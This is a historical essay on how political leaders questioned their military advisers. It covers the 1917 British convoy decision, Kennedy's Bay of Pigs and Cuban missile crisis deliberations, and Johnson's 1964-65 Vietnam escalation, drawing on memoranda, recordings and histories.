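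David Lloyd George, then war secretary, had raised the idea of convoys in November 1916, when he asked Admiral Sir John Jellicoe, who soon became the navy's professional head, whether three warships could escort a dozen merchant ships. Jellicoe answered that merchant ships could not keep close enough together for a few destroyers to screen them. In January a naval staff pamphlet advised against convoys because a larger group of ships made an easier target. Jellicoe also consulted experienced merchant captains, who told him that they could not hold formation and would rather sail alone. Lloyd George, an outsider, faced agreement between naval officers and the merchant captains who knew their own ships.

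On February 1 Germany began attacking merchant shipping without restriction. Lloyd George, now prime minister, met Jellicoe and Admiral Alexander Duff, the head of the navy's Anti-Submarine Division, on February 13. He gave them a paper by Maurice Hankey, the cabinet's secretary, which answered the navy's objections to convoys one by one. Hankey argued that the war had taught less promising recruits far harder skills than keeping formation, and that ships of similar speed could travel together. He also pointed out that the navy always used convoys for its own main fleet and troopships.

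The admirals accepted the principle of convoys but doubted they could find the ships, especially destroyers, to carry it out. Lloyd George did not press them for a full reply and was soon busy with a coming French offensive. When the War Cabinet asked about convoys in March, Jellicoe said he was considering the matter.

Hankey had challenged most of the navy's assumptions, but not the number of voyages that needed an escort. The Admiralty published weekly figures showing about 2,500 arrivals and as many departures. To discourage the enemy, it had included every port call by coastal and short-distance vessels of 300 tons or more. No navy could escort that many ships, and the navy's own officers had relied on the inflated count when they judged convoys impossible.

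On April 18, a member of Parliament named Mr. King came close to exposing the mistake when he asked how many of the sailings were across the Channel, to other European countries and across the Atlantic (Hansard, 1917). The Admiralty's spokesman refused to break down the total because he saw "no useful purpose" in doing so.

Officers in Duff's division, chiefly Commander Reginald Henderson, found the answer at the Ministry of Shipping. Its records showed between 120 and 140 ocean-going arrivals and departures a week, about a twentieth of the published figure. A full convoy system would need at least 70 destroyers. The navy could spare only 20 to 30 immediately, but it planned to introduce convoys gradually. British shipyards would deliver about 15 more destroyers by the end of July, and the United States, which had entered the war on April 6, had promised help.

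The correct count also made the loss rate look much higher. Grey River Argus' *The Submarines* (1917) printed an Admiralty return for one April week, with 2,379 arrivals, 2,331 sailings and 19 large ships sunk. That is about one loss for every 250 movements, but closer to one in 14 if only ocean-going traffic is counted, though some of the ships sunk may have been on shorter routes.

Newbolt says the new figures helped "in some degree", so they were only part of the explanation. Coal ships sailing to France in rough convoys had been suffering fewer losses since February, and overall losses had become too heavy to bear. By May 1 the Admiralty (1917) was telling Washington it had adopted convoys in principle for the Atlantic trade. The German campaign had peaked in April, and by March 1918 shipbuilding exceeded losses.

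Lloyd George later took much of the credit, and historians still argue about how much he deserves. He visited the Admiralty on April 30 to investigate its methods, but Duff had recommended convoys on April 26 and Jellicoe had approved them the next day. Sir Edward Carson, the minister in charge of the navy, accused Lloyd George of "the biggest lie ever told", according to Weapons and Warfare, an unsigned history site. The site gives more credit to Henderson and other younger officers, who risked their careers by writing memoranda in favor of convoys. Breemer (2010), in *Defeating the U-Boat*, blames the navy's professional culture for its refusal to consider convoys seriously. Newbolt is kinder to Jellicoe, who never ruled out convoys and was short of destroyers everywhere.

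Lloyd George probably deserves credit for keeping the question open. The War Cabinet had arranged his visit before Duff made his recommendation, so the prospect may have hurried the admirals, but the mounting losses would have pushed them the same way. He did not find the error that had made the admirals' case look strong. As late as April 23, ministers were asking the navy for forecasts of losses and food supplies, not for a count of the ships that needed escorts. He asked good questions for five months but made little progress until someone looked at another department's records.

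### Did questioning win the wars?

Cohen picked four leaders who won. To show that questioning their generals helped them win, he would also need to look at leaders who questioned their generals and lost, and at leaders who left their generals alone and won. The Globalist's *The Pentagon's House Philosopher* (2002), a hostile review, puts Woodrow Wilson and Franklin Roosevelt in the second group, crediting them with winning the world wars by choosing excellent generals and giving them a free hand. Roosevelt is a poor example. Weigley (1999) notes that General George Marshall, the head of the US Army, disagreed deeply with the president's part in postponing the invasion of France but carried out the decision anyway. Wilson is harder for Cohen to explain, because he did give his commander in France great freedom. Even *Fighting Men*, a favorable review in The National Interest, called the choice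 of cases too narrow, since all four men led Western democracies after 1861.

Cohen does discuss failures, including Vietnam, where he thinks American leaders controlled the bombing but never scrutinized the ground strategy. Newbolt describes another failure, one that Cohen did not select. When Germany was deciding whether to begin unrestricted submarine warfare, the military prevailed over the civilians, who could appeal only to the Kaiser. The decision helped bring the United States into the war. Newbolt was writing an official history for one of the victors, so he had reason to prefer the British system, but his comparison at least covers both sides of the same campaign.

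Adolf Hitler is an awkward case for Cohen because he interfered constantly in operations and lost. Cohen could fairly reply that Hitler dictated to his generals, while the unequal dialogue requires officers who can disagree without losing their jobs. But if every interfering leader who failed is judged not to have held a real dialogue, no case could count against the theory. A fair test would classify leaders by how they treated their officers before looking at who won.

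The Claremont reviewer thinks Cohen credits good procedure for what was really good judgement. On this view, Lincoln succeeded because he was right that the Union had to destroy the Confederate armies, and his close supervision was useful only because it served that idea. Clemenceau managed his generals brilliantly but made a peace that the reviewer considers a disaster. Marshal Foch predicted that it would be "an armistice for twenty years", so he may have judged the largest political question of the war better than Clemenceau did.

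In Cohen's account, Churchill's officers usually changed their views when they could not answer his questions, and he changed his when they could. Cohen does not claim that Churchill usually knew better than they did. Questioning of this kind catches mistakes on both sides, so it would also help a leader of ordinary judgement. However, it cannot give a leader a sound aim. Patrick Garrity, who admires the book, concludes in a later essay for the Claremont Review of Books that no process can replace statesmanship. Cohen learned this when he had to qualify his earlier praise of Donald Rumsfeld's planning for the 2003 invasion of Iraq as an unequal dialogue.

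Questioning also takes time and patience from people running a war. Churchill kept his chiefs up late and kept pressing them for details. In September 1944 Brooke wrote in his diary that the prime minister "talks absurdities and makes my blood boil". In the same entry, he wrote that England would certainly have been lost without Churchill. Brooke's diaries are good evidence that Churchill exhausted his staff, but they do not show what the staff would have achieved with the extra hours.

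A less able leader may ask bad questions or misjudge the answers to good ones. Churchill himself sent two large warships to the Far East in 1941 without effective air cover, and the Japanese sank them. Cohen concedes that Churchill's record on operations was mixed. When PBS NewsHour asked what a country should do without a Lincoln or a Churchill, Cohen replied that Lincoln had only about a month of military service and had never heard a shot fired in anger. Lincoln's strength was asking what the army was trying to do and how it would do it, and Cohen thinks an average politician can ask the same questions.

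Questioning commanders is easier than judging their answers. Lloyd George asked a sensible question in 1916 but had no way to tell that the navy's answer rested partly on a bad count. The civilians in Friedman's survey were as overconfident as the officers, so a politician has no more reason to trust their own certainty that a general is wrong than to trust the general's confidence.

### When leaders should hold back

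Lawrence Freedman, a British historian of war, gives practical reasons for leaders to show restraint in his book *Command*. Dempsey, Raphael Cohen and colleagues, discussing the book in *Book Review Roundtable*, explain that people near the fighting often understand it better than a distant commander, and that communications may fail. Delegating also leaves a leader time for larger questions. But uncontrolled force may stop serving the purpose of the war, and a local clash between nuclear powers could grow into something much worse.

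These reasons count more against running a battle from the capital than against questioning a plan beforehand. Churchill's letters about the Victor exercise took up Brooke's time, but they did not delay an order to troops under fire. If a leader has only an hour with a commander before an operation, that hour is probably better spent on the one or two assumptions that would make the plan fail if they were false than on many small details.

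In *The Right to Be Right* (2011), Feaver divides writers on wartime decisions into two camps. Professional supremacists think the main problem is ensuring that officers get a proper hearing and civilians do not mismanage the war. Civilian supremacists think it is ensuring that well-informed civilians direct the key decisions, even when officers disagree. Feaver had a stake in the argument because he served on President George W. Bush's National Security Council staff when Bush decided to send more troops to Iraq, the article's main case.

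Cohen is a civilian supremacist, although his unequal dialogue gives officers much of the hearing that professional supremacists want. Each camp could cite the convoy dispute in its favor. A civilian supremacist would point out that admirals spent months rejecting a workable defense that a politician had suggested. A professional supremacist would answer that Lloyd George never understood the problem well enough to impose a solution, and that a naval officer corrected the figures.

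## Vague estimates and unstated assumptions: Kennedy from the Bay of Pigs to the missile crisis

When John F. Kennedy became president in January 1961, he inherited a CIA plan to overthrow Cuba's leader, Fidel Castro, with an army of Cuban exiles. President Dwight Eisenhower had approved a program to train guerrillas in March 1960, but by November the CIA was preparing most of the men for an assault from the sea and air. On January 28 Kennedy asked the Defense Department to review the plan. That afternoon his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, questioned whether such a small force could achieve anything worthwhile, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting. He and Kennedy relied for an answer on the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who had not written the plan and knew the exile force only from briefings.

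### What "a fair chance" meant

The plan at that stage was to land about 1,000 men near Trinidad, a town on Cuba's south coast close to mountains where guerrillas were already fighting Castro. Cuba had an army of 32,000 and at least 200,000 militia. The Joint Chiefs sent McNamara their evaluation on February 3 (State Department, *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*). They expected the landing to succeed at first if it met only light opposition, but thought the Cuban army could eventually destroy the beachhead unless the population rose up or more troops followed. They called the supply arrangements "marginal at best" and noted that the men had never practiced a landing from the sea. They also admitted judging the force from second- and third-hand reports. Despite these warnings, they concluded that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success".

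Major General David Gray, who led the staff officers behind the evaluation, later said that by "fair" he had meant a chance of about 30 percent. The evaluation does not include that figure, and Gray had a reason to remember a low one after the invasion failed. Still, 30 percent fits the chiefs' list of warnings better than the odds of 50 percent or more that a civilian might have read into the word.

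A percentage would have cleared up only part of the confusion, because the officers used "a fair chance" for two different outcomes. General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, later explained that "ultimate success" meant overthrowing Castro. But in the detailed study behind the summary, his staff gave "a fair chance" to the more modest goal of holding a beachhead long enough to set up a provisional government and encourage uprisings. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X* adds another reading, in which the fair chance depended on significant local support within two days, a condition that does not appear in the chiefs' sentence.

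On the chiefs' recommendation, three officers went to Guatemala in late February to inspect the force. Because so many people could see the preparations, the officers put the odds against surprising Castro at 85 to 15. The air evaluation warned that the attack would fail without surprise, since one Cuban plane with machine guns could sink most of the invasion fleet. Both judgements appear in a later inquiry's report, which follows the State Department's *Memorandum Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* (1961) in the published record. Together they imply that the plan had at most a 15 percent chance of working. Yet when the chiefs approved the officers' report on March 10, they told McNamara that the plan "could be expected to achieve initial success".

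In April the exiles did achieve tactical surprise and still lost, so the need for surprise was not the plan's only weakness. But a civilian with no military training could have questioned the 85 to 15 figure much more easily than "a fair chance".

### The move to the Bay of Pigs

On March 11 Kennedy said that he could not endorse a plan as "spectacular" as Trinidad, because the United States had to be able to deny its part in the invasion. He wanted a quiet landing, preferably at night. The State Department wanted the exiles to capture an airfield, so that their bombers could appear to be flying from inside Cuba. The CIA produced three alternatives within days. The chiefs reviewed them on March 15 and ranked the Bay of Pigs, which officials called Zapata, as the best of the three. It was a swampy, thinly populated area about 100 miles west of Trinidad.

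The chiefs also wrote that none of the alternatives was as feasible as "the present paramilitary plan", by which they meant Trinidad. McNamara nevertheless believed that they preferred the Bay of Pigs, as he explained in an interview recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*. This baffled Lemnitzer, who had raised the point with McNamara twice and could not see how to put it more clearly in writing. But a hurried reader would have seen the Bay of Pigs ranked first, and might not have realized that "the present plan" was the one the president had just rejected.

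Kennedy knew which site the chiefs preferred. He said so at a lunch on May 16, according to notes by Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, which the State Department published alongside Bowles's *Memorandum From Acting Secretary of State Bowles to President Kennedy* (1961). But neither he nor McNamara had a new estimate for the new site. After the defeat, the people involved described the odds in very different terms.

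| Person | What he was judging | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Gray | What "fair chance" had meant for Trinidad | About 30 percent |
| Lemnitzer | The Bay of Pigs plan | A fair chance, but "of a lower grade" |
| McNamara | The Bay of Pigs plan | "Marginal" |
| McNamara | A popular uprising | Four or five in ten |
| Kennedy | Some success at the Bay of Pigs | "Fairly good" |

Kennedy was more hopeful than the others partly because he believed the exiles could become guerrillas if they lost the beachhead. That was plausible at Trinidad, with mountains nearby, but at the Bay of Pigs the men would have had to cross a swamp and travel a long way. General Earle Wheeler, the director of the chiefs' staff, recalled that Lemnitzer had asked how the force would get out if the landing went badly. Someone replied that the men would fade into the swamps and head for the mountains. Wheeler thought this had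 "less than a fair chance of success", but nobody studied it in detail. The chiefs accepted assurances from the CIA and their own staff that guerrillas had used the area for a hundred years.

After the defeat, CIA officials wrote in the memorandum that the exile brigade had never trained as a guerrilla force either, and that its leaders had shown little interest in the idea. It had been discussed only with battalion commanders and above, to avoid defeatist talk.

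At a meeting on March 29, Kennedy had asked whether the men could slip away into the countryside, and Richard Bissell, the CIA official in charge of the plan, replied that they would have to be withdrawn. Yet in May Kennedy said that the guerrilla option had greatly influenced his thinking. Either he missed the significance of Bissell's answer or later assurances outweighed it. The way officials ran the meetings made this kind of mistake more likely. For secrecy, they usually handed out papers at the start and collected them at the end, and they kept few records of decisions.

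Officials also disagreed, without realizing it, about how much the invasion depended on destroying Castro's air force. Lemnitzer considered control of the air "absolutely vital". Colonel Jack Hawkins, a Marine who was planning the landing for the CIA, had warned in January that leaving Castro's planes and ships intact would be "courting disaster". Kennedy thought control of the air was important but not essential.

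On April 15 eight of the exiles' bombers attacked three airfields, but only five aircraft were confirmed destroyed. The bombers were due to strike again at dawn on April 17, as the landing began. The evening before, Kennedy called off the second attack on the advice of Secretary of State Dean Rusk, who was worried about the reaction at the United Nations. Bissell and the CIA's deputy director protested to Rusk, who offered to let them telephone the president, but they saw no point. Lemnitzer learned of the cancellation at two in the morning. Castro's remaining planes sank a ship carrying ten days' ammunition and crippled another, and the exiles' resistance ended on April 19.

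Kennedy said afterward that he would have let the strikes go ahead if he had thought them essential. So a blunter warning might have changed his decision, but it is less clear that it would have saved the invasion. Two of the four members of the later inquiry doubted that the beachhead could have lasted long without an uprising or open American help, even with control of the air. The other two, Burke and CIA director Allen Dulles, thought that with ammunition and air cover the exiles could have held out much longer and might have set off a wider revolt.

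Hawkins also sent the last reassurance that Kennedy received. On April 13 he reported from the exiles' base that he was more confident than ever that they could overthrow Castro. According to the State Department summary, this largely settled the president's remaining doubts. McNamara had largely disregarded Hawkins because he found him too one-sided. Hawkins knew the brigade better than almost anyone in Washington did, but he had also spent months preparing it for this landing.

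### The inquiry and the chiefs' defense

Kennedy took public responsibility for the defeat, but in private he also blamed the chiefs for failing to warn him, as Correll recounts in *Air & Space Forces Magazine*. Kennedy asked Maxwell Taylor, a retired Army chief of staff, to find out what had gone wrong, with help from Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, and from Burke and Dulles, who had taken part in the decisions under investigation.

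Taylor's group reported in June that the chiefs had let others believe they approved of the Bay of Pigs plan by going along with it. The chiefs had looked at changes one at a time, often after oral briefings, and had different ideas of what the plan involved. The group also criticized the officials running the operation for failing to explain forcefully enough how some of the civilians' decisions would affect it. It concluded that senior civilians had apparently never learned that the chiefs preferred Trinidad, although Kennedy had told its members a month earlier that he knew.

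Lemnitzer argued in his defense that the plan belonged to the CIA. The chiefs had appraised it and offered criticism, but did not think it was their place to approve it. They received the final version two days before the landing, too late to study it. In January they had asked for a broader plan covering what the United States would do if the exiles failed, but the request seems to have got lost in the change of administration.

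These are fair points, but Lemnitzer weakened them when he told the inquiry he was sure the chiefs would have spoken up if they had doubted the plan was feasible. A president who assumed this would naturally take their silence as approval. The CIA did not present the military case against its own plan either. The strongest objection at the final meetings came from Senator William Fulbright, whom Kennedy invited on April 4. The president's other advisers supported the invasion.

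The CIA's inspector general wrote a separate, much harsher review of the agency's conduct. John McCone, who replaced Dulles, burned most of the 20 copies to keep it from the agency's critics, according to the National Security Archive (2026), a research group that later obtained the report's release. Because the CIA hid its findings, future presidents could not easily learn from the failure.

### Kennedy changes how he gets advice

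Two weeks after the inquiry reported, Kennedy told the chiefs in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 55* (1961) that he expected their advice to reach him "direct and unfiltered". He wanted them to volunteer advice as well as answer requests, and he held them as responsible for the military side of covert Cold War operations as for ordinary war. A chief who attended a meeting alone had to speak for all of them. Kennedy also wanted them to be "more than military men" and to fit military needs into the wider situation. This request departed from Huntington's bargain, in which officers leave policy to civilians.

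The memorandum made it harder for the chiefs to say that a plan was somebody else's responsibility. It did not address vague language, and an officer could still have given the president direct, unfiltered advice that an invasion had a "fair chance". McNamara had suggested to the inquiry that officials base decisions only on written documents. That would have helped with the confusion over Trinidad, but not with the phrase "fair chance", which was already in writing.

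Kennedy also put another military adviser between himself and the chiefs. On June 26, two days before he signed the memorandum, he appointed Taylor as his military representative in the White House. When the inquiry proposed a similar post, Burke had warned that its holder would clash with the chiefs if he gave military advice. Kennedy also began including his brother and his speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, in discussions of major crises. Neither was a specialist in foreign affairs, and both could ask basic questions without defending a department.

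### The chiefs' case on October 19, 1962

On October 14, 1962, an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. Kennedy assembled a group of advisers, mostly civilians, that became known as ExComm. Taylor, who had become chairman of the Joint Chiefs two weeks earlier, represented the military. Kennedy met with all the chiefs on October 19 and secretly recorded the conversation.

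The chiefs wanted to bomb the missile sites without warning and blockade the island, and several pressed for an invasion too. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, argued that a blockade alone would give the Soviets time to hide the missiles, and he compared it to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Kennedy worried most about Berlin, where the Soviets could easily retaliate against the Western garrison. If they seized the city, he might have no way to respond except with nuclear weapons. When he asked how Moscow would react to an attack on Cuba, LeMay predicted that it would do nothing if Kennedy made clear that the United States would fight for Berlin. Kennedy did not believe that the Soviets could let Americans kill many Russians without responding.

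LeMay was an authority on bombing, but his prediction was about Soviet politics, of which he had no special knowledge, and Kennedy treated it that way. After Kennedy left the room, the recorder captured some of the chiefs complaining that he was drawn to half measures.

Two days later Kennedy questioned Taylor and the general who would command the air strikes about what bombing could achieve. According to McNamara's notes, Taylor told him that the best they could offer was to destroy 90 percent of the known missiles. Unlike the "fair chance" of 1961, this estimate had a number and a defined outcome, and by saying "known" Taylor indicated that there might be other missiles. The officers added that further strikes would have to follow and would probably lead to an invasion. Kennedy chose the blockade and announced it on October 22.

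Neither Kennedy nor the chiefs knew what an invading force would have faced. The Soviets had about 42,000 troops in Cuba, several times the American estimate, and nearly a hundred nuclear warheads for short-range weapons that could hit a landing force. American intelligence spotted at least one launcher able to fire such weapons, and Taylor wrote to Kennedy about the danger on November 2, after the worst of the crisis was over, according to the National Security Archive (2012). Military planners expected 18,500 American casualties in the first ten days of an invasion even if nobody used a nuclear weapon. Moscow had told its commander in Cuba not to use the short-range weapons without permission, but nobody can know whether he would have obeyed if American troops had been overrunning his positions.

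### McNamara, the Navy and the submarines

McNamara supervised the blockade closely because Kennedy was using it to pressure the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and did not want a battle at sea. He went to the Navy's command center and asked Admiral George Anderson, Burke's successor, what his ships would do if a Soviet vessel refused to stop. Anderson thought the Navy knew how to run a blockade and did not need the secretary's help. The two men later disagreed about how heated the exchange became. McNamara's questions were reasonable, since a captain following normal procedure could have started the fight Kennedy was trying to avoid.

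Close supervision did not remove the danger, however. American ships dropped small practice depth charges to signal Soviet submarines to surface. McNamara had explained the procedure to Kennedy, and Washington had sent a description of it to Moscow, but the submarine crews apparently never received it. The civilians had asked how the signals worked but had not made sure that the crews would understand them. The Americans also did not know that each of the four submarines near Cuba carried a nuclear torpedo. On October 27 the captain of one of them, exhausted and unsure whether war had begun, may have considered firing his. Crew members' accounts differ, but several credit another officer aboard, Vasily Arkhipov, with helping to calm him.

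### Judgement, luck and the cost of distrust

Kennedy's distrust of the chiefs probably improved his decision. On October 16, the first day of the discussions, he too expected to bomb the missile sites. Several days of argument among people with different expertise changed his mind, and by October 19 he was ready to resist the chiefs' unanimous advice to attack. The Bay of Pigs had given him good reason to doubt confident predictions, but it doesn't fully explain why he acted differently in 1962, when he also had more time, better photographs and a far more frightening adversary.

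The blockade was a sensible choice given what Kennedy knew, because it left him free to attack later and gave Khrushchev time to back down. Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles on October 28, after Kennedy had promised not to invade Cuba and had privately agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Yet the blockade also led to the encounter with the submarine, and on October 27 Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American plane without Moscow's approval. Kennedy showed good judgement in not retaliating. It was mostly luck, at least from Washington's point of view, that nobody fired a nuclear torpedo the same day. Good questioning had reduced the ways the crisis could become a war, but it could not reveal weapons that no American adviser knew were there.

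Distrust also did lasting damage to relations between Kennedy and his chiefs. Some of them regarded the settlement of the missile crisis as a defeat, and LeMay told the president so. Kennedy did not give Anderson a second term as head of the Navy. In 1961 he had told the chiefs to advise him directly, but they now depended largely on their chairman, General Taylor, to carry their views to him. This was convenient for Kennedy, who trusted Taylor, but it made it harder for him to learn when the other chiefs disagreed with their chairman. McNamara came away from the crisis convinced that civilians could manage the use of force in fine detail, and he carried that confidence into his dealings with the chiefs over Vietnam.

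## Muted dissent and unexamined strategy: the Vietnam escalation

Lyndon Johnson became president after Kennedy's assassination in November 1963 and kept McNamara as defense secretary. He also inherited a commitment to South Vietnam, which was losing a war against the Viet Cong, communist guerrillas whom North Vietnam supplied and directed. The United States had 23,300 military advisers in the country at the start of 1965 and more than 184,000 troops there by the end of the year, according to *Decisions Indecisions Visions and Revisions*. Johnson escalated in stages: he bombed the North, sent Marines to guard an air base, and then granted his commander's request for 44 battalions. The military advice he received during this period was usually simpler than his officers' actual views.

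### The chiefs' advice on bombing

In a January 1964 memo, the Joint Chiefs urged McNamara to take bolder action, including bombing North Vietnam and possibly sending American combat troops. McNamara passed the memo to Secretary of State Dean Rusk, who replied that his department would always be ready to consider such proposals. *Chairmen in Crisis* (Poole and Andrade, 2013) uses notes of the chiefs' meetings to follow their advice through the year.

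In March McNamara proposed more help for South Vietnam but no open attacks on the North. The chiefs told him that they did not believe this would "turn the tide" without early action against the government in Hanoi. Johnson read a milder version of this warning in a note from Maxwell Taylor, who was still chairman, that accompanied McNamara's report. Taylor wrote that the chiefs found the program acceptable, but that it "may not be sufficient".

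Taylor saw himself as the agent of the president and McNamara, and he thought the other chiefs' plans were too dangerous. At the end of May, while Taylor was at a conference on Vietnam in Honolulu, General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force chaired a meeting of the chiefs in his place. They agreed on a paper that called for destroying as much of the North's will and ability to support the war as was needed to make it stop. Taylor had the paper held back because he was not sure it matched what the chiefs had decided. In a memorandum, General Wallace Greene, the head of the Marine Corps, recorded the suspicion that Taylor wanted to keep the chiefs' views "on ice" until the conference ended. McNamara got the paper on June 2, and three days later Taylor sent him a rebuttal.

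Taylor's objections were reasonable. He feared that a massive attack would raise the risk of war with China or the Soviet Union, and he wanted to leave Hanoi something to lose so that it would have a reason to call off the guerrillas. But the other chiefs' advice had to pass through him.

### How agreed papers hid disagreement

The chiefs had already seen that open disagreement could lead to inaction. In April LeMay and Greene had wanted to expand the war immediately, while Taylor and the heads of the Army and Navy had not. McNamara took no action on their divided paper because, he said, the existing program reflected the majority's view. General Earle Wheeler, who succeeded Taylor as chairman in July, valued unanimity more. He thought his job was to speak for the chiefs as a group and persuade civilians to accept their advice.

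Each service had its own idea of how to win. In September LeMay wanted to destroy the most important targets in the North at once. General Harold Johnson, the new head of the Army, argued that the war would be won in South Vietnam and along its borders. He thought that if moderate bombing did not stop Hanoi, it was "illogical" to expect heavier bombing to do anything but increase Hanoi's support for the guerrillas. According to an official Defense Department history of 1965, the Air Force opposed sending large ground forces.

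Despite these differences, the chiefs agreed that month on a paper that barely departed from their earlier recommendations. Wheeler told the president about the split on September 9 but played it down, saying that two chiefs accepted Taylor's argument that South Vietnam was too weak for drastic action just then. This made the disagreement sound like one about timing, whereas General Johnson had questioned whether heavier bombing would work at all.

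Disagreement among the chiefs did sometimes reach the president. In October, McNamara forwarded him a paper that set out each chief's opinion. It also listed options ranging from air strikes and mining ports to landings on the North's coast and ground troops "as required". A list that long includes something for every service but does not help a president work out which measures would decide the war.

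### The decision to bomb gradually

Days before the November 1964 election, Viet Cong mortars killed four Americans at Bien Hoa air base. The Joint Chiefs proposed bombing all 94 targets on their list over about a month. President Johnson held off, and a group of officials drew up three options: continue as before, bomb hard and fast until Hanoi gave in, or bomb gradually while offering talks. Only the chiefs wanted fast bombing. Westmoreland (the American commander in South Vietnam), Taylor (by then the ambassador there) and the admiral commanding US forces in the Pacific all preferred a slower approach.

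Wheeler told the chiefs on November 27 that their recommendation had no chance, and asked whether they wanted to change it. Greene said the United States could succeed only by making this an American war, and the public was not ready for one. If that could not be changed, he said, it might be better to leave and resist communism somewhere else. Nobody took up the point. Poole and Andrade call this a major lost opportunity. They argue that gradual escalation left the public unprepared for a long war, whereas a dramatic escalation might have pushed people to decide for or against it.

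On December 1 Wheeler gave Johnson the chiefs' case for destroying the North's main airfields and fuel stores within three days. He warned that the communists would win unless the United States acted soon. Johnson listened carefully and said he agreed "absolutely" about fighting on favorable terms, but he chose gradual bombing. Wheeler believed that Johnson, Rusk and McNamara had settled the matter before the meeting. The campaign, Rolling Thunder, began in March 1965.

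The chiefs' joint recommendation reached the president, but the doubts that individual chiefs had expressed in private, General Johnson's about bombing and Greene's about public support, mostly did not.

### The SIGMA war games

The Pentagon had already tested the bombing in a series of war games called SIGMA, in which teams played the opposing governments and umpires judged the effects of each move. The first game of 1964 ran from April 6 to 9, with three teams of about 15 players from the military, intelligence agencies and other parts of government, according to the Hoover Institution's *Sigma I 64 Final Report*. Wheeler led the team playing North Vietnam in a second game late that summer, according to Kempster (1985) in *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*. LeMay and McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, also took part in the series.

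*The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) found that the games from 1962 to 1967 kept reaching the same result, even with different players and scenarios. The American team bombed, North Vietnam kept fighting, and the war became long and costly. The director of one 1964 game concluded that the North could probably withstand any punishment South Vietnam was then able to inflict. According to the report on the April game, the United States would also need strong support from Congress and the public.

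These results impressed some of the players. George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, asked Rusk why they were considering air strikes that a recent game had shown to be ineffective. Other participants dismissed the games. LeMay thought they gave too little weight to air power, and McNamara thought they gave too much to human emotions and too little to calculations of damage. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results got past McNamara to the president.

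LeMay's objection had merit, because umpires decided whether the bombing worked. If they assumed that the North would hold out, the result would only reflect that assumption. The same Pentagon staff ran every game in the series, so the agreement between games is weaker evidence than it looks. But the games should still have led someone to ask the chiefs how much damage would make Hanoi stop, and why they thought so.

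Jost's *Bureaucracies at War* treats the games' results as information that badly designed institutions kept from the president. This is only part of the explanation, since Bundy had played in the games himself and saw the president constantly. He knew the results and did not believe them. Wheeler, who had played the enemy, later recommended heavier bombing. He may have concluded that gradual bombing would fail but heavier bombing would not.

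### From guarding an air base to 44 battalions

On February 22, 1965, Westmoreland asked for Marines to protect the air base at Da Nang, which American planes were using to bomb the North. Taylor supported the request but had serious reservations, according to *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 4*, a section of the Defense Department's secret history of the war. He thought sending the Marines would remove the last barrier to an American takeover of the ground war.

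Taylor had warned that the first deployment would lead to more, and the Joint Chiefs soon showed that he was right. That spring, in a memo the State Department later published, they asked McNamara for an Army division to fight guerrillas in the central highlands and for a South Korean division. But Johnson could approve Marines to guard an air base without deciding whether to fight a ground war, and they landed in March.

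On June 7 Westmoreland asked for enough troops to bring the total to 44 battalions, 34 of them American. When Wheeler asked whether this would be enough, Westmoreland said no and could not predict how many more he might need, according to The VVA Veteran, a veterans' magazine.

In a telephone call that Johnson recorded, McNamara told him that the chiefs unanimously supported Westmoreland, largely because "the commander says he needs it" (the University of Virginia Press' *Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara on 10 June 1965*). If so, Johnson learned little from their agreement beyond what Westmoreland thought. Johnson suggested asking former president Eisenhower, but McNamara warned that Eisenhower also tended to back the commander.

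Westmoreland wanted ten more American battalions at that stage, or 45,000 men, but McNamara wanted to send five, or about 25,000 men. Johnson complained that battalions and brigades meant nothing to him and asked for the number of soldiers. McNamara said he had a definite limit in mind and knew that the chiefs did not, which made the question hard to debate with them. He advised Johnson to hear both sides the next day, leave the matter open, and send down a decision once he appeared to have thought about it. When Johnson asked how far they were going to go, McNamara said he did not know.

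By June 30 McNamara had given up his limit. In another call, which the University of Virginia Press also transcribed, he told Johnson that the mistake at the Bay of Pigs had been to go in "with too little force". That was an odd lesson to draw, because the invasion's planners had never settled their assumptions.

The chiefs did have longer-range estimates. In late July Greene told Johnson that the war would take five years and 500,000 troops. McNamara was then proposing about 175,000 troops by the end of 1965 and perhaps 100,000 more in early 1966, according to Vassar College's *Summary of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara's Memo to President Johnson*. Greene's troop estimate was close to the American peak of about 543,000 in 1969, but the war lasted longer than he predicted. He also told Johnson that he thought the public would back the war, although he had doubted this in November.

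Johnson heard Greene's estimate of 500,000 and discounted it. Days later he told Senator Richard Russell that the chiefs "express themselves fully to me" but that some were "awfully irresponsible", and he gave the estimate as an example (*Lyndon Johnson and Richard Russell on 26 July 1965*, University of Virginia Press).

### The untested theory of attrition

Westmoreland planned to use his new troops in a war of attrition, killing enemy soldiers until North Vietnam could not or would not replace them. For this to work, the Americans had to find the enemy, force it to fight, and inflict losses faster than Hanoi could replace them, all before the American public lost patience.

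Johnson and Ball questioned parts of this theory on July 21, according to the State Department's *Notes of Meeting*. Ball asked whether the Viet Cong might avoid large battles, as they had against the French. Wheeler agreed they might, but said constant harassment would force them to fight somewhere. Johnson asked why Hanoi would not match 100,000 more Americans with 100,000 more of its own men. Wheeler answered that larger enemy units would be easier to destroy. He gave a 50-50 chance that more Northern troops would arrive, though he thought Hanoi would be foolish to risk a quarter of its army in the South.

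These were good questions, and Wheeler's answers needed testing. He said the enemy would lose whether it hid or massed its forces. In the notes, nobody asks what would happen if the Viet Cong fought in small units at times they chose, or how many men Hanoi could replace each month. McNamara admitted he did not know what tactics the enemy would use against 175,000 Americans.

Johnson and McNamara also had reason to distrust any count of enemy dead. On July 2 McNamara told the president that American and South Vietnamese forces had killed at least 500 people in the past few days, most of them from the air. He guessed that three-quarters of those killed from the air were not guerrillas (the University of Virginia Press' *Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara on 2 July 1965*). Johnson asked for future reports to separate women and children from fighting men. In the same call he asked McNamara to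 explore whether the United States could be sure of winning if it used everything it had, or whether three Viet Cong could keep the war going indefinitely.

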